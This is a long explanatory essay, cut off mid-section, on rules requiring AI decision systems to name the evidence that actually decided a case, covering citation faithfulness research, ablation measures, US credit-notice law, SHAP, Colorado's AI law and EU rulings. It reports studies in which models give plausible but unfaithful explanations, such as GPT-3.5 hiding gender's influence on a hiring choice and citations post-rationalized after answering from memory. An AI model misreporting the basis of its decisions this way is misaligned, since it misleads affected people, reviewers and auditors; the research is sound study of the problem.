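# Requiring AI Decisions to Name Their Decisive Evidence

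## What it means for evidence to be decisive

Decisive evidence is the information without which a decision would have come out differently. When an insurer, bank or public agency uses an AI system to make or recommend decisions about people, others may later want to know which information was decisive. Some laws require the organisation to tell them. A US lender, for instance, must give rejected applicants a notice of its reasons. Apart from legal requirements, many AI products attach links or quotations to statements in their answers, and some researchers train models to report which of the supplied documents an answer depended on.

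These arrangements all assume that the evidence a system names is the evidence that decided the case. This can be false even when the named evidence is genuine and relevant. A system can base its decision on one document but cite another that supports the same decision, and a person reading the citation would find nothing wrong with it.

### Who uses named evidence, and for what

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law in the United Kingdom and advises organisations on explaining decisions made with AI. The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* lists three groups of recipients: the people a decision affects, the staff who work with the system's output, and the auditors or outside reviewers who monitor it.

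A person affected by a decision may want to contest it. If she knows the reasons, she can argue that they are bad, and if she knows what data the system used, she can point out errors or omissions. Either challenge will help her only if it concerns evidence that the decision depended on. An applicant can spend weeks correcting an income figure and gain nothing if the system refused her because of an old address.

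An auditor samples many decisions to look for patterns, such as reliance on a factor the law forbids, while an overseer must approve or stop a single decision. Operators may also use the factors a model names to diagnose errors and choose which outputs to escalate, as Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues note in *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026). If the model names the wrong factors, operators look at the wrong part of the input.

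The legal requirements for an explanation are much the same across these uses. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017), written by lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, reviews when US law demands explanations from people. It concludes that an explanation should let an observer determine how far an input was "determinative or influential". In practice, the explanation should answer at least one of these questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar cases came out differently. Asking for decisive evidence means asking the second question. The paper recommends holding AI systems, for now, to the standard of explanation that the law applies to people. That standard is not especially high, since the paper also notes that people are notoriously inaccurate when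 they give reasons after the fact.

### Existence, support and cause

The evidence a system names for a decision can have some of these three properties without the others. First, the evidence exists and the system quotes it accurately. Second, it supports the decision, meaning that a competent reader would count it as a reason for deciding that way. Third, it caused the decision, meaning that the outcome would have been different if the system had not received it.

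A reviewer can search the file to confirm that the cited document exists, then read it to judge whether it supports the decision. Neither check shows whether the document caused the decision, because its text is the same whether or not the system relied on it. To investigate that, someone has to change the system's input and run it again, or examine its internal workings.

Researchers use "citation support", or often "citation correctness", to mean that the cited source backs the statement it is attached to. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation faithful only if its source supports the statement and also had a causal effect on it. They call a citation post-rationalized when the model reached the answer without the source and cited it anyway.

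*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) measured the properties separately for a language model that sorts bank alerts about possible money laundering, using synthetic alerts and transactions. When the model worked from supplied documents without further checks, 96% of the items it cited existed in the file. In 83% of its sentences, the cited item contained the names and figures that the sentence mentioned. The researchers then removed an important cited item and ran the model again to see whether it would stop citing the item and adjust its reasoning or decision accordingly. It scored 57% on this test. The test of support was lenient, since a source can contain the right figure without supporting the conclusion, so the gap between existence and support may be larger than measured.

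A legal experiment found a wider gap. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) told seven open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) to name the legal authority behind each verdict. Across four sets of legal tasks, the models named the correct authority in 66.7% to 100% of their answers. In one of those sets, a model reads an excerpt from a US court decision and picks the holding that belongs to it. Replacing the name of the cited precedent with "Doe v. Roe", while leaving the rest of the excerpt alone, changed the choice in 0.0% to 21.7% of cases, depending on the model. That need not be a fault, because the surrounding text may well be enough to identify the holding. But it means the choice usually did not depend on the precedent's name, which a reader would take to be the ground of the decision.

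### Plausible explanations and faithful ones

Research on explaining AI models made the same distinction before chatbots began to cite documents. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. In the paper's example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there, because the judge would trust an explanation that misrepresents how the model reached its prediction.

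In a small test reported in *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old, which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse. One was a 54-year-old man and the other a 26-year-old woman, each with a line about character and skills. Over 100 trials, the model chose the woman 74% of the time. Its explanations mentioned skills or traits and age, but never gender. The researchers then swapped the genders and changed nothing else. If age and skills had driven the choice, the model should have kept choosing the 26-year-old. Instead, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time, and some of its explanations now praised her experience. Each explanation was plausible on its own, and gender's influence became visible only after the swap.

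Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness. A person who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Showing that people make better decisions with the explanations than without them does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when words were highlighted, and their decisions would improve, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

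They also warn against requiring explanations to be perfectly faithful. An explanation is shorter than the process it describes, so it always leaves something out, and a determined critic can find an input on which it misleads. They propose measuring how faithful an explanation is for a particular task or kind of input, and asking whether that is faithful enough for the intended use.

### Answers from documents and answers from memory

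A language model produces text piece by piece, each time computing which piece is likely to come next given everything before it. Training adjusts the model's parameters, often billions of numbers, until these predictions are good. In the process, the parameters come to store many facts, which researchers call parametric memory. A model can use this memory to answer "What is the capital of Germany?" without a document.

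Parametric memory is hard to update and impossible to inspect by reading, so developers often supply documents as well. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named this technique in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, and it is usually called RAG. They split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and converted each into a list of numbers representing its content. Their system converted each incoming question in the same way, found the passages whose numbers matched most closely, and placed them next to the question in the text that the language model read. The model then wrote its answer as it writes any other text, predicting each piece from the question, the passages and its parameters together.

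This procedure does not separate the two sources, the retrieved passages and the model's parameters. On one set of real search questions, the system of Lewis and colleagues answered correctly in 11.8% of the cases where no retrieved passage contained the answer. The source could also change in the middle of a phrase. When the system began to write the title *The Sun Also Rises*, a passage mentioning the novel had a strong influence. That influence faded after the first word, and the model could finish the title from its parameters.

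When a supplied document and a model's parametric memory agree, the model can produce the same answer from either. Suppose the document reads "The capital of Germany is Berlin" and the model answers "Berlin", citing the document. Wallat and colleagues use this case to show that a faithful citation and a post-rationalized one can look identical. They argue that a faithful model answering from memory would cite itself or nothing.

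We can tell whether a model's answer came from a document or from its own knowledge only when the two disagree. *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) tested four open-weight models on simple facts with different one-sentence documents. Asked for the capital of France, a model answered "Paris" both after reading that the capital is Paris and after reading an irrelevant sentence about snow. It answered "Tokyo" when the document falsely said the capital was Tokyo and the model was instructed to prefer relevant documents over its own knowledge. This shows that the model can take its answer from a document, but not where "Paris" came from when the document was true.

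A model's memory also affects answers that do depend on a document. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) replaced the real people, places, dates and numbers in 100 Wikipedia excerpts with invented ones, keeping the structure of each text and its questions. All nine models tested, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoned worse over the invented versions, by up to 15.7 percentage points on one type of question. When they failed, they rarely gave the answer that was true of the real excerpt, so they were not simply reciting stored answers. Familiar material seems to have made the reasoning itself easier, and citing a document could not record this effect.

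### Measuring influence by removal

If reading cannot establish the cause, one can remove evidence and see what happens, a method researchers call ablation. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a collection of tests for models that quote passages in support of their outputs, defines two measures. Both start from the probability the model gives to its decision when it has the whole input.

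Comprehensiveness is the fall in that probability when one removes the named evidence and keeps the rest:

comprehensiveness = p(decision | everything) − p(decision | everything except the named evidence)

Sufficiency is the fall when one keeps the named evidence and removes the rest:

sufficiency = p(decision | everything) − p(decision | the named evidence only)

High comprehensiveness means that the evidence was influential. Sufficiency is scored in the opposite direction, so a low score means that the evidence was nearly enough by itself.

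In an invented insurance case, a homeowner claims for water damage, and the system has three documents. A is an inspector's report that describes slow seepage, which the policy does not cover. B is a record of two earlier water claims at the same address. C is the claim form. The system denies a claim whenever it puts the probability of denial above 0.5, and it denies this one, citing A.

| Documents supplied | Probability of denial |
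|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.90 |
| B and C, without A | 0.88 |
| A and C, without B | 0.30 |
| A alone | 0.35 |
| B alone | 0.86 |

For the inspector's report (A), comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.88 = 0.02 and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55. For the record of earlier claims (B), comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.86 = 0.04. The record was the decisive evidence, because removing it reverses the decision and the record alone nearly reproduces the original 0.90. Removing the report makes almost no difference, and the report alone would not have led to a denial.

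Yet the citation of A passes every check a reader can make. The report exists, the quotation is accurate, and the policy allows denial for slow seepage. Suppose that the two earlier claims came from the previous owner of the house. The homeowner could have explained that in one letter. Instead she pays for a second inspection, and even if it persuades the insurer to strike A from the file, the system still denies the claim at 0.88. The overseer finds the report sound and approves the denial, and an auditor who tallies the stated reasons records one more denial for seepage and learns nothing about the earlier claims.

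Evidence can have high comprehensiveness without being decisive. If the probability without B had been 0.60, B's comprehensiveness would have been 0.30, but the system would still have denied the claim. A document's effect also depends on which other documents are present. In the table, adding C to B raises the probability from 0.86 to 0.88, while adding C to A lowers it from 0.35 to 0.30. If two documents contain the same fact, removing only one of them may change nothing.

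The measures can rank explanations quite differently from human readers. DeYoung and colleagues compared ways of picking out the words that made a model judge a film review positive or negative. One used attention weights, numbers inside the model that govern how much each word contributes to the next stage of computation. Another, LIME, reruns the model on altered versions of the text and fits a simple formula to the results. Attention agreed better with the words people had marked as evidence, scoring 0.417 against 0.280 for LIME. But removing the words LIME ranked highest lowered the model's confidence more, by 0.187 on average against 0.129 for attention. This test somewhat favors LIME, because LIME is itself built on altering the input.

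Commercial models often return a decision without a probability, but researchers can still count how often the decision changes over repeated runs. Pawar and colleagues, who work at the bank BNY, used this method to test models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. In one task, a model read an invented client profile with 18 fields, chose one of 13 financial advisers, and named the three fields that had influenced it most. The researchers then changed one field at a time. In 57.6% of responses, at least one unnamed field affected the choice more than the weakest of the three named fields. When they kept one field and blanked out the others, the figure was 58.1%. On a second task, rating prompts for risk, the two figures were 25.8% and 8.9%. The tasks are not quite comparable, because each client profile had 15 unnamed fields that might have more influence, while each prompt had only three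 or four risky elements in total.

The two tests also agreed only weakly. When Pawar and colleagues ranked the named client fields by the effect of changing each one, and again by how well each one alone preserved the choice, the rankings correlated at 0.18 to 0.35, depending on the model. A rule that requires a system to name its decisive evidence therefore has to specify which test applies. Someone contesting a decision mainly needs to know what would change it, while an overseer may care just as much whether the evidence on the screen would have been enough without the rest.

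## Reasons for refusing credit in the United States and Europe

Since Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) in 1976, US lenders have had to give their reasons for refusing a credit application. The act also forbids them to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. Lenders must also give reasons when they close an account, worsen its terms or decline to raise a credit limit. A lender must normally notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application, and it can either include the reasons or explain how to ask for them.

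Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires this adverse action notice to be specific and give the principal reasons for the decision. Writing that the applicant did not meet the lender's internal standards or did not reach the qualifying score is not enough.

### Factors actually considered or scored

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, publishes an official interpretation of it. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* requires the reasons for a refusal to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that used a scoring system to refuse credit may name only factors that the system scored, and it must name every factor that was a principal reason. The lender must do so even when the applicant will not see what a factor has to do with repaying a loan, and the CFPB gives the age of a car as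 an example.

The rule therefore excludes reasons that support a refusal but did not contribute to it. Suppose an applicant has a short credit history and works in a trade that the lender's model associates with default. If the model scores only the trade, the lender cannot give "length of credit history" as a reason, even though many lenders would consider it a good reason to refuse her.

The interpretation comes closest to requiring decisive evidence when a lender decides in stages, for example by scoring an application and then having an employee review it. If the applicant passes the scoring but the employee refuses her, the reasons must come from what the employee reviewed, even if the score used some of the same factors. If the score falls between approval and refusal and the employee then refuses her, the reasons must come from both stages. If the lender automatically refuses anyone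 with a particular factor, such as a past bankruptcy, it must name that factor.

The connection is looser within a single score, because a factor can lower the score substantially without having made the difference between approval and refusal. The lender also doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason. Regulation B sets no number of reasons, but the CFPB thinks that more than four are unlikely to help, so in practice a lawful explanation can consist of four short phrases.

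A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender that used a credit score to disclose the score and the main factors that lowered it. Listing those factors does not satisfy ECOA, because they explain only the score, and the lender may have considered other things too.

### One refusal, from score to notice

This hypothetical example shows how a lender arrives at its four phrases. The lender awards points for six factors and approves anyone who scores at least 200. One applicant scores 170.

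| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, all applicants | Average, applicants who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of card limits in use | 20 | 45 | 38 |
| Recent applications for credit | 25 | 40 | 30 |
| Length of employment | 22 | 32 | 34 |
| Age of oldest account | 28 | 36 | 35 |
| Income compared with debts | 30 | 37 | 39 |
| Missed payments | 45 | 40 | 26 |
| Total | 170 | 230 | 202 |

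The official interpretation describes two acceptable ways to choose the principal reasons. The lender can pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants. In this example, those are card use (25 points below), recent applications for credit (15), employment (10) and the age of her oldest account (8). The lender can instead compare her with people who scored at or just above the pass mark. Her four largest shortfalls are then card use (18), employment (12), income compared with debts (9) and the age of her oldest account (7), so recent applications are no longer on the list.

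The lender then looks up a standard phrase, called a reason code, for each factor and prints the phrases on the notice. Two lenders using the same scorecard could lawfully give the same applicant different reasons.

Neither list shows her what would have changed the decision. She was 30 points short. Card use was the largest reason by either method, but if she had used no more of her card limits than the average applicant, she would have gained only 25 points and the lender would still have refused her, at 195. If her length of employment had also been average, she would have passed with 205.

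Many lenders now use models that have no fixed points for each factor. XGBoost, a popular method, adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, and the effect of one factor can depend on the others. To obtain a number for each factor, lenders commonly apply an attribution method after the model has made its prediction. One of the best known is SHAP. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, give its basic equation:

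f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₘ

Here f(x) is the model's output for the applicant and φ₀ is a baseline, such as the average output for all applicants. Each other term is the part of the difference between f(x) and φ₀ that SHAP assigns to one factor. To calculate these terms, SHAP starts from the baseline and fills in the applicant's values one at a time, recording how much the output changes at each step. The change can depend on which values were filled in earlier, so SHAP averages over all possible orders.

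On the scorecard above, the order makes no difference. With all applicants as the baseline, the SHAP value of each factor is the applicant's points for that factor minus the average. The values range from −25 for card use and −15 for recent applications up to +5 for missed payments. The six values sum to −60, the difference between the applicant's score of 170 and the average score of 230. With this baseline, SHAP gives the same ranking as the first of the CFPB's methods. With barely approved applicants as the baseline, it gives the same ranking as the other method.

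When factors interact, the ranking becomes harder to use. Suppose a model puts the risk of default at 10% for a typical applicant, and the lender refuses anyone above 15%. An applicant with a new job and high card balances gets 22%. The model might raise the risk only when both factors are present, or either one alone might be enough to raise it to 22%. SHAP assigns 6 percentage points to each factor in both cases, so the lender would print the same two reasons. But in the first case, the applicant can win approval by changing either factor, while in the second, the lender will refuse her again even if she pays off her cards.

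### Two circulars and their withdrawal

As lenders adopted such models, some could no longer say with confidence why a model had refused someone. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) states that ECOA applies to every credit decision whatever the technology, so a lender may not use a complex model if doing so prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. A lender also cannot defend itself by claiming that it does not understand its own model.

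In an endnote, the CFPB addressed methods that explain a prediction after it is made, such as SHAP. Because these methods only approximate the model, a lender must be able to validate their accuracy, which the CFPB warned may be impossible for less interpretable models. In the terms generally used for explanations, the lender must show that its reasons are faithful to the model as well as plausible.

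A year later the CFPB addressed its own sample notices, which include a checklist of common reasons. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) says that lenders may not tick the nearest item if it does not accurately describe the principal reason. If a model refuses someone because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be acceptable, even if the lender believes that the profession matters because of future income. If a lender cuts a credit limit because of where a customer shops, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender would likely have to give more detail, such as the type of establishment or goods that counted against the customer.

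The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025. The withdrawal had limited effect, because circulars are policy statements and do not themselves impose legal requirements on lenders. ECOA, Regulation B and the official interpretation still require specific and accurate reasons, with no exception for complex models. The rule against ticking the closest item also predates the 2023 circular, which quoted it from the commentary on Regulation B's sample forms.

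Lenders and applicants lost the regulator's view of how the old rules apply to machine learning, in particular the demand that lenders validate their attribution methods. The official interpretation offers little help with validation. It accepts any method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of its two comparisons, but both comparisons assume that the applicant has a separate score on each factor. A model without such scores provides no benchmark for judging similarity. A lender using SHAP can therefore reasonably argue that it complies, while an applicant can reasonably object that the lender never validated the method.

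### Testing the tools that choose the reasons

Such checks are possible. FinRegLab, a US non-profit research organisation, and researchers at Stanford's business school tested explanation tools that lenders can buy. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023), Blattner, Stark and colleagues gave seven technology companies the same credit models and had each identify what drove the models' predictions. They also tested a set of open-source tools.

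They built the models from the 2009 to 2017 credit records of a representative sample of US consumers. The simplest was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted factors much as a scorecard does. The others were an XGBoost model, a small neural network that used a few items from the credit report, and a large one that used hundreds. Four of the companies also contributed their own models.

The researchers tested a tool's fidelity by changing the features it had named and observing the effect on the model's prediction. They also checked whether different tools named the same features, which they called consistency, and whether people could use the results, for example to help a refused applicant improve her chances.

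Some of the tools identified relevant information about how the models behaved, but no tool or approach performed best on every task. Blattner and colleagues stress the choices that users make in designing, setting up and monitoring the tools. The study therefore weakens the excuse that nobody can explain a complex credit model. It also gives a lender no grounds to assume that its reasons for refusing credit are accurate merely because it bought them from a specialist company.

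Two tools can disagree without either being wrong. The two lists for the invented applicant were both exact, but they differed because they compared her with different people. Fidelity is a more useful test for a regulator than agreement, because tools can agree on a wrong answer.

Lenders may also be tempted to have a language model write the reasons. Geng and colleagues tested this with GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained a logistic regression and an XGBoost model on 39,239 loans from the online lender LendingClub, with 24 features for each loan. They then calculated which features had contributed most to each prediction for 500 loans, using SHAP for XGBoost and the model's weights for the logistic regression.

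When the researchers supplied this ranking, the language models copied it almost perfectly. The only error in 3,000 outputs was Claude's change of "Number of Delinquencies in Past 2 Years" to "2 Months". On a real notice, a customer with no recent delinquencies might dispute this claim, which the lender never meant to make.

The models did badly when they had to find the reasons themselves. They received the applicant's data, the predicted probability of default and whether the borrower had defaulted, and had to name the four most important features. On average, 6% to 23% of the features they named were among the true top four. Picking four of the 24 features at random would score about 17%. Claude and Gemini scored below chance for the logistic regression, at 6% and 7%. Two worked examples in the prompt raised the best result to 52% for the regression and 38% for XGBoost.

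The poor result may be partly due to how the researchers ranked the regression's features. They multiplied each weight by the applicant's value without comparing that value with other applicants', so a feature that is large for every borrower could rank high for every borrower. But the XGBoost results, which do use a baseline, were also close to chance without examples.

Newer language models would probably follow the format better, but the main difficulty is missing information. Many different credit models could give the same applicant the same probability of default for different reasons. A language model that is given only the application and the result cannot tell which credit model it is explaining. Geng and colleagues suggest that the language models fell back on general assumptions about credit risk. Relying on those assumptions would make their reasons sound right to a loan officer,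 but would also make them unreliable as explanations of a particular credit model.

### What Colorado adds in 2027

US states have begun to add their own duties. Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 in lending, housing, employment, education, insurance, health care and essential government services. It replaces an earlier Colorado AI law that never took effect. The new law exempts most health-care providers and health plans, so it does not apply to most refusals of medical cover.

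The Act covers software whose output "materially influences" a decision, meaning it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. This applies even if a human makes the decision, so a Colorado bank cannot avoid the duties by having an employee sign off on each refusal. California's new rules, which also start on 1 January, cover only systems that make a decision without meaningful human involvement (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

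Within 30 days of an adverse decision, the organisation must describe in plain language what it decided and what part the system played. It must also explain how to request further details, including the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data used. The applicant can ask to correct inaccurate data, but not a prediction or score. The applicant can also ask for a human to reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have authority to overturn the decision, must look at the available primary evidence, and may not simply defer to the system. The reviewer must also have access to the principal factors behind the system's output, so inaccurate attributions could mislead both the reviewer and the applicant.

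A notice under ECOA can also satisfy Colorado's law, but only if it contains everything the state requires. Four reason codes alone would not be enough, because they do not describe the system's role or the applicant's rights under that law.

The Act does not require a notice to include the reasons for the decision. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft dated August, would add a requirement to give specific principal reasons. If one of them was an inference about the person, the organisation would have to identify the inference and the data behind it, and if one was a score, it would have to disclose the score. In one of the draft's examples, a landlord who charges double the usual deposit must tell the tenant that she scored 82 out of 100 for the risk of property damage, based on her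 rental history and credit score.

Such a notice traces the decision further back than a federal notice typically would, to the records that produced the score. The tenant can check whether those records are correct, but she does not learn whether a corrected rental history would have lowered the deposit.

The department issued a revised draft in October, and businesses objected again. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, argued that several provisions still went beyond the statute and asked for at least twelve months to comply after the final rules appear. Only the state attorney general can enforce the Act's disclosure and review duties, and individuals gain no new right to sue. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give an organisation 60 days to correct any violation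 that can be fixed.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

European law approaches the matter through data protection. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. Exceptions include decisions necessary for a contract and decisions to which the person has consented, but in both cases the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 lets people obtain their personal data and, for automated decisions of this kind, "meaningful information about the logic involved".

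In credit scoring, one company often calculates the score and another decides what to do with it. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered this arrangement in the *SCHUFA* case of 2023. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the court held that calculating the score already counts as an automated decision if the other company "draws strongly" on it when dealing with the person.

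In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU turned to what a person may learn about an automated credit assessment. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, identified as CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her insufficiently creditworthy. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrecy protected anything it had not already told her.

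The company that assessed CK's credit had told her that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that indicated very good credit. A Vienna court later saw clear signs that this information was untrue, because the assessment actually used had led to her being refused over a payment of 10 euros a month. If the court was right, the explanation CK received matched neither the refusal nor its cause.

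The Vienna court appointed an expert, who listed what CK would need, including her data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received on each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert said the agency should also let her check this information by supplying scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR entitles a person to this much information, and whether she must be able to verify that the explanation is true.

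The CJEU held that Article 15 gives CK a genuine right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. She must be able to understand which of her personal data the system used and how. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed account of every step would meet this requirement, because most people could not understand them. The complexity of a system does not excuse a company from explaining it. If the agency had used one assessment for the phone company and shown CK another, it would have to explain the difference.

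The word "actually" serves much the same purpose here as in the American phrase "actually considered or scored". The CJEU then went further than the American rule by saying that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far different personal data would have led to a different result. Such an explanation identifies what was decisive. For the invented applicant with 170 points, it might read: "With average card use alone you would have scored 195, and we would still have refused you. With average length of employment as well, you would have scored 205, and we would have approved you."

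An outsider can also test this kind of statement. A regulator with access to the system can enter the changed data and check whether the result is as described. The applicant's four reason codes contain no prediction that could be tested this way. However, many different changes could have produced an approval, and the company chooses which to mention. It could pick changes that nobody can make, such as being ten years older. The CJEU also offered this kind of statement only as one explanation that a national court might accept, so companies can propose others.

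Austrian law had denied access, as a rule, whenever it would compromise a business secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion, but that the company need not disclose trade secrets to the person affected. The company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much that person may see. The same applies to data about other people, such as the comparison scores on the expert's list. In the hardest cases, therefore, an authority or a judge may have to check whether the explanation is true, because the person affected will not see enough to do so.

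### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a second right to an explanation. It covers decisions based on the output of most kinds of system that the Act lists as high-risk, including those that assess individuals' creditworthiness. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she believes that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the organisation that used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

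Article 86 covers decisions that the GDPR may not, because it applies even when a human made the final choice and gave the system's output only some weight. But it requires a less precise explanation. A bank could comply by describing its model's role and listing the main elements of a refusal, without explaining how the model used the applicant's data. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so an applicant in a case like CK's would still rely mainly on the GDPR.

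The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, made Article 86 applicable from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the chapter on high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies them is in the chapter the Commission proposed to postpone. A delay would therefore probably leave the right in Article 86 with little practical effect until that chapter applies.

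### Whether the reasons help anyone contest a refusal

A company can comply with most of these rules and still give the person no basis for challenging its decision. Kerry Thornhill, a master's student at the University of North Texas, made this criticism in an October 2026 comment on Colorado's rules. Contestability's *Making review rights usable* argues that a right to human review requires more than an invitation to appeal. The person must be able to identify the grounds of the decision, investigate what may be wrong with them and raise an objection that matters. Knowing which categories of data a bank used is not enough to do this.

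In the invented example, the problem arises even though every reason is accurate. The applicant's notice lists card use, recent applications, length of employment and the age of her oldest account. It doesn't tell her how far she was below the pass mark or how much each factor counted. She sensibly spends a year paying down her cards, because card use is listed first. The lender then refuses her again, at 195 points, and has complied with the law both times.

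The notice was also meant to help applicants who never contest a refusal. In its 2022 circular, the CFPB cited court decisions and a Senate report that give the American rule other purposes. Lenders who know that they must explain themselves have less freedom to discriminate, even if no applicant complains. Applicants also learn something about how lenders judge them, and some will discover that a lender relied on wrong information. Even a bare phrase can be enough to reveal such an error. Someone who has worked for the same employer for 20 years will know that something is wrong if the notice gives "length of employment" as a reason.

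This is a good defense of requiring reasons, but only if the reasons are true. A lender that reports the reasons its software ranks highest, without testing the ranking, may not find out that its model relies on a stand-in for race. The applicant with 20 years at one employer learns of the error only if employment really lowered her score. The defense also fits European law less well, because the CJEU held that the main purpose of Article 15 in automated decisions is to let people give their view and contest the outcome. By that standard, the criticism holds for any explanation that leaves out what would have changed the result.

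Even people with a strong right to an explanation can wait a long time for one. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the credit agency had not told CK enough, and that ruling was final and enforceable. She was still in court trying to have it enforced when the CJEU gave its judgment in February 2025.

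## Public agencies and the rule against reasons supplied afterwards

US federal agencies, like lenders, generally have to give reasons when they deny a request. If the decision is challenged in court, the judges consider only the grounds the agency gave when it decided. If those grounds fail, the agency loses, even if its lawyers have since found better ones.

### Only the grounds given at the time

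Lawyers call this the Chenery rule, after the Supreme Court's *SEC v. Chenery Corp* (1943). While the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, was reviewing plans to reorganise a utility company, the company's managers bought some of its preferred stock. They paid about $328,000 for shares that would have a book value of about $1.16 million in the new company. The SEC did not accuse them of fraud, but it approved the reorganisation only on condition that they give up the shares for what they had paid plus interest. It said the courts' existing principles of fairness required this.

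The courts had established no such principle. Before the Supreme Court, the SEC argued instead that its long experience with reorganisations justified a strict rule, because managers control the timing and terms of the process. The Court accepted that the SEC might have the power to decide on that ground, but the SEC had not done so. The Court sent the case back, holding that it must measure the SEC's action by what the SEC did, "not by what it might have done".

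The Court gave two reasons for this. First, Congress had given the SEC, not the courts, the job of judging what was fair to investors, so a court that upheld the order on a ground the SEC had never adopted would be making that judgement in its place. By contrast, an appeals court reviewing a trial court upholds a correct result reached for a wrong reason, because it can supply the right reason itself. Second, judges cannot review a decision unless they know the considerations behind it.

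The SEC then reconsidered the case and reached the same result, this time relying on its experience and the purposes of the statute. The Supreme Court upheld the new order in 1947. Justice Jackson complained in dissent that the Court was approving the same order it had earlier struck down.

His complaint has some force. The managers won their first case and still lost their profit. They did get a reason they could challenge on its merits, from the agency entitled to give it. But nothing in the procedure showed that the new reason had produced the second decision. The SEC already knew which result it preferred, and it knew from the Court's opinion which kind of reason would survive review.

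The Supreme Court decided *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020) by applying the same rule. In September 2017 Elaine Duke, the department's acting head, ended DACA, a program that protected from deportation about 700,000 people who had come to the United States as children. Her memorandum relied on the attorney general's view that the program was unlawful. Nine months later, with the case already in court, her successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, wrote a second memorandum adding policy reasons.

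The Court refused to consider the added reasons. Nielsen could have made a new decision with new reasons, but she had left Duke's decision in place, so she could only explain Duke's reasons more fully. The Court considered only Duke's reasons and found the decision arbitrary, partly because Duke had not considered keeping the protection from deportation while ending its benefits, such as work permits. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that people who challenge an agency should not have to chase a moving target. Justice Kavanaugh disagreed about Nielsen's memorandum because he thought the rule should exclude arguments invented by lawyers during a lawsuit, but not an official explanation by the head of the department.

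The rule can exclude a true account as well as a false one. In January, the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, declined to credit the US health department's claim that it had examined a doctor's new evidence and rejected it on the merits. The claim may have been true, but the department had not said so in the administrative record. Conversely, an agency that writes down a false reason on the day it decides has complied with the rule. Under Chenery, a court checks when the agency gave its reason, and it needs some other means to find out whether the reason is true.

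### The official's mind

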